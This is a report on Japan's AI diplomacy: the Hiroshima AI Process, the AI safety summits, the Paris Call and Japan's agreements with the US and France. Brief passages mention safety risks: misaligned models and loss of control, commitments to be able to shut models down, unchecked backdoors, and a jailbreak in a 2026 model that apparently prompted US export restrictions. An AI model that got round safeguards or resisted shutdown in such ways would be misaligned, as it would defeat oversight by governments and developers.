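# Japan at the AI safety summits and in bilateral and UN AI diplomacy

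## Japan's aims in AI diplomacy and three readings of them

Japan's government uses AI diplomacy to try to influence how other states govern artificial intelligence. Since 2023 it has taken part in the international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain, signed cooperation texts with partner governments and backed AI resolutions at the United Nations. Its best-known contribution is the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary rules for AI developers that the G7 group of advanced economies agreed on while Japan was chair. Some observers see Japan as a bridge between Europe and the United States, some as an ally aligning itself with Washington, and some as a host whose texts are easy to join because they require little of those who join.

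*AI Diplomacy*, an overview by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the goal as "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" and names two sets of partners: like-minded countries and the Global South (broadly, developing countries). The ministry also states a commercial purpose, "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business". In the second half of 2025, Japan started AI programmes with India, the Southeast Asian states of ASEAN and Central Asia, and announced training and governance help for Africa. China is courting many of the same governments. In *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Tagui Ichikawa of Hitotsubashi University expects Japan to continue its outreach for that reason.

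### The Hiroshima AI Process

The Hiroshima AI Process is named after the summit Japan hosted in May 2023, where G7 leaders ordered talks on generative AI about six months after the release of ChatGPT. On 30 October 2023 the leaders issued a statement and two documents for organisations developing advanced AI systems, the International Guiding Principles and the International Code of Conduct. In December they included both in a Comprehensive Policy Framework and widened the principles to cover "all AI actors", including ordinary users, whom they urged to improve their digital literacy.

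The code has eleven actions. Much of it is general, but the passage on testing is fairly specific. As quoted in *Will AI safe havens undermine global stability?* (Combs, 2024), developers "commit to devote attention" to systems that make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, and to models that copy themselves or train other models. All of this is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and declarations that set expectations without legal penalties.

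For the code's first fifteen months, outsiders had no common way to tell who followed it. Italy took this up during its G7 presidency in 2024. The G7 finalised a Reporting Framework that December, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, opened it on its website on 7 February 2025, according to the *News & Updates* log of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Developers that volunteer to apply the code answer a questionnaire about their practices, and the answers become public. Companies helped design the framework. The telecoms group NTT, for example, joined the OECD task force that worked on it, according to the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026).

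Nineteen organisations filed reports in the first round, in 2025. *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), counted 25 by 4 May 2026, so growth has been slow. In March 2026 the OECD opened a pilot of a revised framework that should make reporting easier for smaller firms.

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to spread the documents beyond the G7. The group is for governments that support "the spirit" of the process. Nordot (2024) reported that Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, pledged that day to take the lead in formulating global regulations on generative AI. His pledge went much further than anything the members had agreed to.

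The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group began with 49 countries and regions and had 66 by March 2026. Its membership is weighted towards the EU. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) lists 57 countries plus the European Union, and the EU and its 27 member states make up nearly half of those names. The list also includes the United States, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, but not China.

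Thirty-four of the 66 members attended the group's second in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. Nine took part at ministerial level, and Japan was the only G7 country among them, according to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). At the meeting, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) agreed to carry out an action plan "on a voluntary basis". The plan covers workshops on the Reporting Framework, World Bank courses on building AI capabilities, and a joint study of interoperability, the degree to which complying with one country's rules also counts as complying with another's. The Japanese ministry, Singapore's infocomm regulator and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea lead the study.

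### Soft law at home, and the offices that work abroad

Japan asks of other countries roughly what it asks of its own companies. In April 2024 the government merged its older guidance into the AI Guidelines for Business, which are non-binding and in line with the Hiroshima code. Parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, which took full effect that September. It gives businesses only "duties to endeavor", as Hiroki Habuka puts it in CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025), and companies face penalties only if they break existing laws, such as those on privacy or copyright. The AI Basic Plan, which followed on 23 December 2025, is "not a regulatory code", according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In June 2026 the government published a draft revision of the plan that promises closer work with foreign agencies and AI developers against misuse, the *Japan Herald* reported in *Japan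 to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. Ichikawa argues that guidance of this kind may work in Japan because most businesses there comply with it, but that habit does not extend abroad, and a Japanese firm selling in Europe has to meet the EU's binding AI Act. In Ichikawa's account, Japan can neither set de facto standards as the United States does nor drive global standardisation as the EU does, so it seeks agreement on core principles that let each country keep its own rules. If foreign rules fit the Hiroshima code, Japan keeps its light regime and its exporters avoid building a separate compliance system for every market.

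Several ministries share the diplomacy. The Foreign Ministry covers the summits, the United Nations and agreements with partner governments. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications runs the Friends Group through an Office of AI Policy in its Global Strategy Bureau. The industry ministry, METI, has an international office for information policy. The AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and made up of all cabinet ministers, sits above them. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), a government-backed body for AI evaluation and safety guidance, works with its counterparts abroad. *Japan's Latest Science and Technology Policies* (Kiuchi 2025) lists thirteen ministries and agencies connected with it. By Ichikawa's account, however, only the communications and industry ministries have officials who know AI technology, and the Cabinet Office borrows most of its staff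 from those two on short postings.

### A bridge between Brussels and Washington

Ichikawa states the bridge reading most directly, arguing that Japan has a "relatively neutral position" towards the other players despite being in the G7, and that as the group's only Asian member it can ease suspicion that global standards are Western. On this reading, when the Americans and Europeans disagree, Japan can talk to each separately and nudge both towards a consensus.

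Habuka thinks Japan could become a "trusted nexus" in a fragmented field because its approach to AI regulation overlaps with both the American and the European ones. Like the United States, Japan prefers to regulate AI sector by sector, under existing law, rather than through one comprehensive statute. Yet its business guidelines recommend most of what the EU requires of companies with high-risk systems (risk management, technical documentation, transparency, quality control). Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) provide some evidence that these approaches are compatible. They compared AI regulation across the G7 states with the Hiroshima code and found a high degree of interoperability.

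Ayako Takemi of the University of Tokyo extends the idea beyond the G7. In the *Journal of Digital Media & Policy*, Takemi uses the term "bridge-weaving diplomacy" for Japan's strategy of first getting the divergent G7 members to agree on a common text, then working to bring in other countries through the Friends Group.

The historical case is stronger than these recent accounts suggest. Jiang Tianjiao and Zhang Shuyan (2026) make it best in *日本参与人工智能国际规则制定探究*, a Chinese study of Japan's part in AI rule-making. They trace the role back to 2016, when Japan put draft principles for AI research before G7 ministers in Takamatsu. Japanese experts then took the draft to the OECD, and in 2019 Japan brought AI onto the G20's agenda for the first time. Jiang and Zhang call Japan a "middleman" that aligned the principles of the three bodies, and they stress that it did so by bringing draft text.

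This view calls for some caution because several of its proponents have ties to the Japanese government. The government supported Ichikawa's paper, and Takemi has done advisory work for it. Yutaka Matsuo, who places Japan "in the middle ground" between promoters and regulators of AI in an article by the Government of Japan, chairs the government's AI Strategy Council. Official speeches also use the bridge image differently. The Government of Japan's *Co-creation of the Flow of Change* (2024) bases its promise to "act as a bridge" on Japan's being one of the OECD's few Asian members, not on a position between the EU and the United States. To Europeans, Japan can also look like a partner rather than an intermediary. *Can Japan teach Europe how to balance AI development with democratic values?*, from the think tank ECDPM, describes the EU and Japan as building a "middle power" approach together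 in a world that the United States and China dominate.

### An ally that moves with Washington

Timing is the best evidence for this reading. In the first half of 2024, the ruling Liberal Democratic Party and the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team both recommended new regulation of large foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Japan seemed to be "moving in parallel with its allies", Habuka writes in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (2025). After Donald Trump won re-election, tough regulation in the United States became less likely, and Japan settled on a light touch as well. According to Ichikawa, the party had proposed regulation less to reduce risks in Japan than to avoid criticism for having inadequate legislation. This supports the reading because a government that watches its peers when deciding whether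 to legislate will tend to change course when the largest of them does.

Nigel Cory comes closest to stating this reading directly in *Japan's Draft AI IP Code Misses the Mark, Undermining US Alignment*, where he writes that Japan "has spent years standing shoulder to shoulder with the United States" against heavy-handed AI rules. The pattern continued in September 2026, when the United States hosted the G20's innovation ministers. Jiji Press reported in *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) that the ministers called on countries to refrain from regulation that would hinder technological innovation, and that METI's minister, Ryosei Akazawa, attended for Japan. Jiang and Zhang, reviewing earlier research, report the view that Japan still treats the United States and Britain as its main AI partners and wants a leading place among US allies in the Indo-Pacific.

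Most of this evidence, though, shows only that Japan's position aligns with Washington's, not that Japan is following Washington. Japan had settled on non-binding guidelines by January 2022, well before Washington turned against regulation, and the two governments may dislike the same rules for their own reasons. Cory was in fact objecting that Tokyo was about to break with Washington. Japan's draft code on intellectual property would have AI developers disclose how they train their models and on what kinds of data, or explain publicly why they do not. More recently, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026) describes plans to include reducing reliance on other countries' AI in Japan's national security documents. That presumably means American AI above all, since American models lead the market.

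### A convener of texts that are easy to join

David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, took the sceptical view when the Friends Group started. In GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI* (2024), he said that Japan wants to influence how others regulate AI but will "nudge countries, not judge countries". He doubted that the process could produce more than "statements of high-level principles with limited value".

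The government partly concedes the point about design, saying that the drafters kept the wording of the principles and the code somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could agree on them. In the same Government of Japan article, Matsuo considered it an achievement that they included any specifics at all. A text that Washington and Brussels can both accept without changing policy has probably not required much of either. The same objection applies to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's finding, since a sufficiently general code will be compatible with almost any country's rules. On this reading, the Friends Group's growth from 49 to 66 members mainly shows how little joining requires, and the 25 company reports are a better measure of commitment.

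A more favourable reading deserves equal weight. Takemi, in *Cultivating Cooperation through Sustained Dialogue* (2026), argues that the foundations of cooperation were "cultivated rather than declared". Questionnaires, consultations and three-hour breakout sessions gave officials and companies a shared vocabulary and practices they could compare, and Takemi counts such convening as a form of leadership. Joël Naoki Christoph, in *Regulating artificial intelligence*, likewise treats Japan's soft rules as a deliberate strategy rather than a sign of falling behind. Boling's forecast also predates the Reporting Framework, which has produced something more concrete than principles, though only for a few dozen organisations at most, all of them volunteers.

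### What would tell the readings apart

Japan's signatures from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence for choosing among the three readings, because Washington, Brussels and Tokyo were mostly willing to sign the same things in those years. The readings differ on harder cases.

Japan's signature on an AI summit text is consistent with all three readings, because it doesn't show whether Japan helped shape the text or only endorsed it. If Japan is a bridge, the drafting record should show Japanese wording or a compromise that Tokyo brokered. If Japan is mainly a convener, its influence will appear in follow-up meetings and membership lists instead.

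If Japan is an ally that follows Washington, it should side with the Americans when they and the Europeans disagree, as they have openly since the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. One departure might be an accident of drafting, but repeated departures would be very hard to reconcile with that reading.

The Council of Europe's AI convention tests whether Japan accepts binding rules, since a state that ratifies the treaty takes on legal obligations once it is in force. The United Nations tests whether Japan accepts universal rules, because China has a seat there but not in the Friends Group. Some Japanese figures have acknowledged this gap. Combs reported that Shigeo Yamada, then ambassador in Washington, warned in December 2024 that lax rules in one country could create "AI safe havens" and admitted that multilateral efforts had not fully engaged authoritarian states. Masaaki Taira,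 a former digital minister, went further in 2026, insisting that AI governance must include China as a participant, according to his hosts' account in the Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age*.

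## Japan's part in the AI summits, from Bletchley to the Paris Call

Japan endorsed the main government texts of all four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. It very probably also signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security from a separate meeting that France hosted on 9 November 2026. The United States did not endorse two of these texts, both from meetings that France hosted.

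| Meeting | Who took part for Japan | Did Japan endorse the text? | Did the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Prime Minister Kishida (online), a vice-minister (in person) | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Kishida (recorded video), a vice-minister (in person) | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | A vice-minister (in person) | Yes | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Prime Minister Takaichi (recorded video), an adviser (in person) | Yes | Yes |
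| Paris Call, November 2026 | Takaichi (online) | Yes, on the later of two official lists | No |

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain called the Bletchley summit to discuss the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It opened on 1 November 2023, two days after the release of the Hiroshima principles and code. Kishida joined the leaders' session online, according to *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a set of Japanese Cabinet Office slides on Japan AISI and the summits. Takuo Komori, a parliamentary vice-minister (a junior political post) at the communications ministry, attended in person.

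Komori told the ministerial session about VoiceTra, a translation app from a state research institute, according to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications of Japan, 2023). The topic suited the agenda's section on AI's opportunities better than its section on frontier risks. His side meetings were probably more useful, because there he discussed the next steps of the Hiroshima AI Process with British, Italian, American and Australian counterparts.

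Japan was one of the 28 countries that, with the EU, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, 2023). The signatories accepted that frontier models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and agreed to support a network of scientific research on the subject, but they did not promise to legislate or to carry out any tests.

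Leaders at the Seoul summit met online on 21 May 2024. Kishida sent a recorded message and regretted that he could not take part live. In *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session, Video Message by KISHIDA Fumio* (2024), he called the summit and the Hiroshima AI Process "complementary to one another", arguing that deeper talks on safety would help get developers to apply the Hiroshima code. He also pointed out that everyone represented in the session had already joined the Friends Group. *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* (2024), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, adds the practical aim of working with partners towards "interoperable safety evaluation methodologies".

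At Seoul, ten countries and the EU issued a leaders' declaration, and 27 countries adopted a ministerial statement, though the Cabinet Office's slides are inconsistent about which text the 27 adopted. Japan joined both texts, which are soft law, and another Japanese vice-minister attended the ministers' meeting in person. The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals, while the ministers agreed to work on criteria for deciding when a model's risks become severe.

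### Japan AISI in the network of institutes

The Seoul summit also encouraged cooperation among the AI safety institutes that several governments were setting up. An international network followed later in 2024, with ten members including the United States and the EU. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Japan AISI, established in February 2024, leads the network's work on joint testing, according to the Cabinet Office of Japan.

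Japan AISI was small for such a prominent role. Cabinet Office slides prepared shortly before the New Delhi summit put its staff at 31, some of whom also held posts elsewhere. The British institute had more than 200. Japan AISI wrote guides for companies because it lacked the staff and money to do much else. It could not build its own evaluation tools or carry out its own evaluations, and it did not check models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves). Among the work it shared with partners was a dataset for making the output of Japanese-language models safer, which the National Institute of Informatics had built and Japan AISI supplied to other countries under its own name.

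Japan's role in the network up to then rested more on coordination than on technical strength, which fits the reading of Japan as a convener. The government has been trying to change this. On 19 December 2025 Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since that October, ordered the institute to expand to 200 staff, on the British model. A supplementary budget of 8.8 billion yen, up from 380 million the previous year, is meant to let the institute develop its own tools and examine frontier models for safety and security in advance.

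### Paris and New Delhi

France accepted only in-person participants at the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister for foreign affairs, while the United States sent its vice-president.

Japan signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, and slides from Japan's Cabinet Office list the country among the supporters. The official copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 60 signatories, including Japan, China, India and the EU, but not the United States or Britain. Later counts reach 64. A British spokesperson said the statement had too little practical content and little on global governance, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

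The signature committed Japan to very little. The signatories agreed on broad priorities, such as wider access to AI and making it sustainable "for people and the planet", and reaffirmed an earlier promise at the United Nations to start a global dialogue and a scientific panel on AI. Even so, Japan's decision to sign is evidence against the idea that it simply follows Washington. Britain, which is at least as close an ally of the United States, did not sign, so Japan could have declined without being the only other ally to do so. Japan signed alongside France, Germany, Italy and Canada, and also signed the Framework Convention during the summit.

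The New Delhi summit of February 2026 does not help distinguish between the readings, because nearly everyone joined its declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Japan is on the list, as are the United States, Britain, China, Russia and Iran. This broad agreement came with weak commitments. The short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and the signatories mostly "take note" of platforms and playbooks that others may use if they like.

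Takaichi addressed the leaders by video, and her special adviser Yoshimasa Uno attended in person, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Video Message by Prime Minister TAKAICHI at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Much of her message promoted Japan's own programmes. In *Video Message from Prime Minister Takaichi for AI Impact Summit* (2026), she presented the Hiroshima AI Process as the source of the first international norms for generative AI, announced that an Indian AI company had joined its circle of partners, and invited ministers to the Friends Group meeting in Tokyo the next month. The declaration does not mention the Hiroshima AI Process by name.

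### The G7 takes up frontier models

The G7 returned to frontier risks later that year under France's presidency. Regulation, security and access to advanced systems were up for discussion at the Evian summit in June, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). Takaichi attended a working lunch on AI there on 17 June and called for action on the "serious risks posed by frontier AI" and for better cybersecurity in finance, telecommunications and electricity, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026). The chief executive of Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, attended alongside those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

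The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States taking part. France, as chair, issued a statement on the security of frontier models that covers malicious use and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The ministers considered creating a dedicated high-level group to coordinate the G7's response if a serious problem developed quickly, but did not decide to do so. They preferred to use existing work, and the chair's statement includes the Hiroshima Reporting Framework in a short list of suitable tools (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

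Japan gains from this choice. 春夏冬 argues that a new body would have meant a new contest over who designs and leads it, whereas Japan can bring a framework it already helps run. Communications minister Hisayuki Fujii offered Japanese help with risk assessment and information sharing. He also proposed using the Friends Group, which had grown to 70 countries and regions by August, to spread the G7's values. The number of organisations reporting under the framework had also risen, to 31 by early October. Only seven were Japanese, the same number as in the first round in 2025, so all the net growth came from abroad.

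### What the Paris Call asks for

The Paris Call, which governments and AI companies signed together, is more specific than the summit texts. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) sets out the signatories' three main commitments.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should cover misuse, especially for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as misaligned models and loss of control. They would publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that others can compare them, and share material such as test methods in a public repository.

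The commitment on accountability goes furthest, calling for "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and credible independent evaluation. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Governments recognised a need for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

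The signatories also committed to sharing information on serious incidents and to early warning. The wording here is more tentative, and they only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments made one concrete promise, to offer secure channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks.

The declaration sets no deadlines or penalties. Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration has no means of enforcement. How much Japan has to change depends largely on what counts as a standard that a national authority has "established or recognized". If the AI Guidelines for Business qualify, it needs to change almost nothing, but if the phrase means standards that an authority can enforce, Japan has signed up to something its 2025 AI law does not provide.

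### Whether Japan signed the Paris Call

Published accounts conflict on whether Japan signed the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands published a list that added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and gave 9 November as the signing date for all nine governments. According to the headline and photo caption of Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026), published on 11 November by the German-language site Sumikai, Takaichi called for more AI safety but did not sign.

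The Dutch list deserves the most weight because it is an official record from a government that signed, and it is later than the Canadian list, which carries a notice that the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated". Canada had evidently posted an earlier version of the statement. Its copy lacks the word "verification" in a passage on what the signatories want urgently, while the Dutch copy and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), both include it. Ziegler's report may be based on the earlier list, although the report came out a day after the Dutch list.

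It is not certain that Japan signed. Tokyo does not seem to have announced a signature, and Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) covers only what Takaichi said. The Dutch list adds Japan but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company that is on the Canadian list. A clerical mix-up is conceivable, but the Dutch list also adds Britain and Sierra Leone, so an ordinary update is the simpler explanation. A statement from Japan's foreign ministry or a French list that includes Japan would settle the matter.

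Assuming Japan did sign, this is better evidence of independence than its signature in Paris in 2025, because it is now one of nine signatories rather than one of 60 or more. The United States is on neither list, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed as companies. The new list does little to support the view of Japan as a bridge between Brussels and Washington, because the EU, Germany and Italy are missing from it too. Japan was in a small group with Britain, Canada and France.

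### The bid to host a summit

Takaichi wants Japan to host one of the next AI summits. On 19 December 2025 she told government agencies to work towards holding it as early as possible, according to Jiji Press's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan*. She announced the intention abroad in her New Delhi message. President Macron welcomed and supported it in April 2026, according to a summary by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). Takaichi raised it again at Evian and at the Paris meeting in November.

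Japan has no confirmed date for hosting a summit. Switzerland had already said it would host in 2027, so the Cabinet Office was planning for 2028 or later, and it had heard that other countries were also interested. The host city, budget and guest list were still undecided. The Cabinet Office hopes that hosting will spread the Hiroshima AI Process and attract foreign companies and investment in fields such as robotics, where it thinks Japan can win.

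### Author or endorser

The clearest trace of Japan in these texts is their mention of the Hiroshima AI Process. The signatories in Paris in 2025 included it in a long list of existing initiatives, and the Paris Call lists it first among the efforts that laid the groundwork. These mentions show that Japan's project has become a standard reference, but not that Japan drafted any of the text. France, Britain and Canada had their own reasons to cite a process they had helped create as G7 members.

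Japan most likely endorsed summit texts that others wrote, and had its influence earlier, through G7 documents on which the hosts could draw. Japan's own accounts of the summits report its speeches at some length but do not credit its delegates with any of the agreed wording, although ministries usually publicize such successes. The Paris Call's promise to publish evaluation results in a comparable format resembles the Hiroshima Reporting Framework, and Japanese officials may have suggested it, but anyone who wanted comparable results would probably have arrived at the same idea. The best example of influence through the G7 is its statement of October 2026, which includes the Reporting Framework among the tools for the work ahead.

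No Japanese prime minister attended any of the four summits in person. The Cabinet Office of Japan compared the delegations that the G7 countries, the EU, India, South Korea and China sent to the first three, and Japan was the only one of the eleven that never sent a full minister or anyone more senior. This also gives some reason to doubt the reading of Japan as a bridge, which requires it to broker compromises, because a vice-minister is poorly placed to broker one between presidents.

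Leaders' attendance is a limited measure of a country's commitment. The leaders' session at Seoul was online for everyone, and officials usually settle most of a summit text before the leaders meet. Japan sent only a vice-minister to Paris in 2025 but signed the summit statement, which the United States did not sign despite sending its vice-president. Takaichi did go to Evian, where the G7 discussed frontier AI. The G7 governments already share the Hiroshima code, and Japan's work has had its most visible effect among them.

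## AI agreements with the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe

Japan's AI agreements with the United States have different priorities from its agreements with European governments. Its 2025 memorandum with the Trump administration is mostly about exports, adoption and industry standards, while its 2026 statement with France puts safety and international governance first. The 2024 agreement with President Biden included the Hiroshima AI Process, but the 2025 memorandum does not mention it. None of the three documents is legally binding.

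| Subject | US, April 2024 | US, October 2025 | France, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety institutes | Work together on standards, methods and evaluations for AI safety | "Refocus" on innovation, measurement and industry standards | Joint research on safety, security and evaluation |
| International governance | Win more support for the Hiroshima AI Process | No mention | Hiroshima AI Process, G7, G20, OECD and UN |
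| Standards | Compare Japan's guidelines with a US framework | Develop industry standards and promote their export | Support international standards in related fields, such as chips |
| Trade | Welcome company investment in both countries | Promote Japanese and US AI exports | Help companies enter each other's markets |
| Money | $110 million from companies, for universities | None committed | None stated |

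### The 2024 texts with the Biden administration

When Kishida visited Washington in April 2024, he and Biden agreed on the *United States-Japan Joint Leaders' Statement, Global Partners for the Future* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024). The statement begins with defence and gives it the most space. In a short passage on AI, the leaders welcomed $110 million in university research partnerships and committed to advancing the Hiroshima AI Process and to closer work between the two countries' AI safety institutes.

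One US-Japan AI partnership links the University of Washington with the University of Tsukuba, and another links Carnegie Mellon with Keio. NVIDIA, Amazon, Arm, SoftBank Group, Microsoft and nine Japanese companies provided the $110 million in funding, with no money from either government, according to the US Embassy in Tokyo's *The United States and Japan Announce Two New University-Corporate AI Partnerships* (2024).

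In the accompanying *FACT SHEET* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024), the two governments set out plans to help each other establish their safety institutes and to collaborate on "interoperable standards, methods, and evaluations for AI safety". They also pledged to authenticate and label official content, and to detect AI-generated material, "to the extent possible and appropriate".

The same fact sheet indicates how much Japan's AI industry relied on American suppliers. Microsoft planned to invest $2.9 billion in AI and cloud computing in Japan over two years, and Amazon Web Services about $15 billion by 2027. Sakura Internet and SoftBank, which sell computing power to Japanese developers, were getting their processors from NVIDIA.

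### Comparing Japan's guidelines with the American framework

The most practical result of the 2024 cooperation is a two-part comparison of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first part, NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, lists the two documents' terms side by side, including "reliability" and "robustness", and the second compares their concepts. The parts are dated 30 April and 18 September 2024, according to slides from the Japan AI Safety Institute.

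NIST's *Crosswalk 2* lists no differences for 33 of its 39 topics. The other six mostly differ in emphasis. NIST recommends red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, while the Japanese guidelines only mention the risk of such attacks. NIST wants someone to be responsible for shutting a system down safely when it is retired, while Japan wants companies to tell those affected. Japan's guidelines go further on a few points, such as incentives for reporting problems after a system is in use.

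The score of 33 out of 39 probably overstates the match. According to a footnote, the phrase means no *major* conceptual differences, so smaller ones may exist. Japan chose the passages that count as addressing each topic, and some of the matches are weak. On risk tolerance, for example, one section of a Japanese appendix is matched to seven NIST subcategories.

The comparison can save some work for a company that uses both frameworks, but it removes no legal barrier because both are voluntary. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* includes similar comparisons for Singapore and South Korea, so the comparison gives Japan no special standing with Washington.

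### The Technology Prosperity Deal

On 28 October 2025, Kimi Onoda, Japan's science and technology minister, and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, signed a memorandum of cooperation in Tokyo. AI is the first field in the memorandum, ahead of others such as quantum computing, fusion and space. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office, Government of Japan, 2025) states explicitly that it creates no binding rights or obligations and commits neither side to spend anything.

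The two governments intend to promote "pro-innovation" AI policy and the adoption of a "Japan and U.S.-led AI technology ecosystem". They want to export every layer of it, including hardware, models, applications and related standards. They also plan to rigorously enforce "existing protection measures", presumably mainly export controls.

As in 2024, the governments want to understand each other's guidelines and make them interoperable, and their institutes work together. But the memorandum calls for "refocusing" the institutes' partnership on promoting innovation. The Trump administration has renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the word "safety" appears in the memorandum's AI clauses only in the name of the Japanese institute.

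The United States probably supplied much of this wording. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* describes the same "refocusing" of the partnership with South Korea's safety institute, and says both deals "advance American interests" through coordinated AI exports. McKenzie (2025), in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea*, found the two deals very similar to one that Britain had signed a month earlier.

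On the day of the signing, Kratsios said in Japan, "We reject global governance of AI innovation," and added that the United States wanted bilateral agreements like this one instead. Japan has spent years promoting the multilateral Hiroshima AI Process, so its signature on a memorandum that omits it is good evidence that Japan is a follower. But the concession was small, because Japan already favoured light regulation and the memorandum does not stop it from pursuing the process elsewhere. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official, told McKenzie that tangible results from the deal could take years.

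### American control over frontier models in 2026

In spring 2026 Japan needed American consent to use Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic that could find weaknesses in software almost instantly. Japanese banks wanted to test their defences with it before criminals had similar tools. Finance minister Satsuki Katayama raised the threat with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 11 and 12 May. She told him that allies should respond "in concert", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026) of 12 May. She also told reporters that Western partners had to prevent "non-like-minded parties" from weaponising such technology.

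Three weeks later, on 2 June, Katayama announced that the Japanese government and some financial institutions could use Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for strengthening cyber defences. She said that day, in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), that the two finance ministries had arranged the access. She was "very grateful" to the American officials involved, and described Anthropic as a private company "at least in principle", with the US government taking a leading role.

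Ten days later the US government barred foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", from using two newer Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). Anthropic believed the government acted because of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, in Fable 5. The company then withdrew both models from all users, according to *米国政府はなぜ最先端 AI を停止させたのか* by 新田 and 田邉 (2026) of Japan's Daiwa Institute of Research. The two analysts call the order a turning point in AI governance and attribute it to fears in the Trump administration that AI was nearing a level that directly affects national security.

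Katayama asked the United States to explain its restrictions on AI use, according to ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026). The request was mild, but it was public and came from a minister who had thanked Washington two weeks earlier. Sakana AI also reacted by launching a model positioned as an alternative, according to Constantin's *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (2026).

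The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The Technology Prosperity Deal had not protected Japan from the restrictions, because it covers AI exports but contains no promise of access to American models.

### Britain

Japan and Britain launched a digital partnership in December 2022 and agreed the Hiroshima Accord, a much wider pact, in May 2023. Kishida discussed the accord with British visitors in February 2024, according to the UK-Japan 21st Century Group's *Chairmen's Summary* (2024). He cited fighter technology, renewable energy and semiconductor supply, but not AI, as examples of what the two countries had built together.

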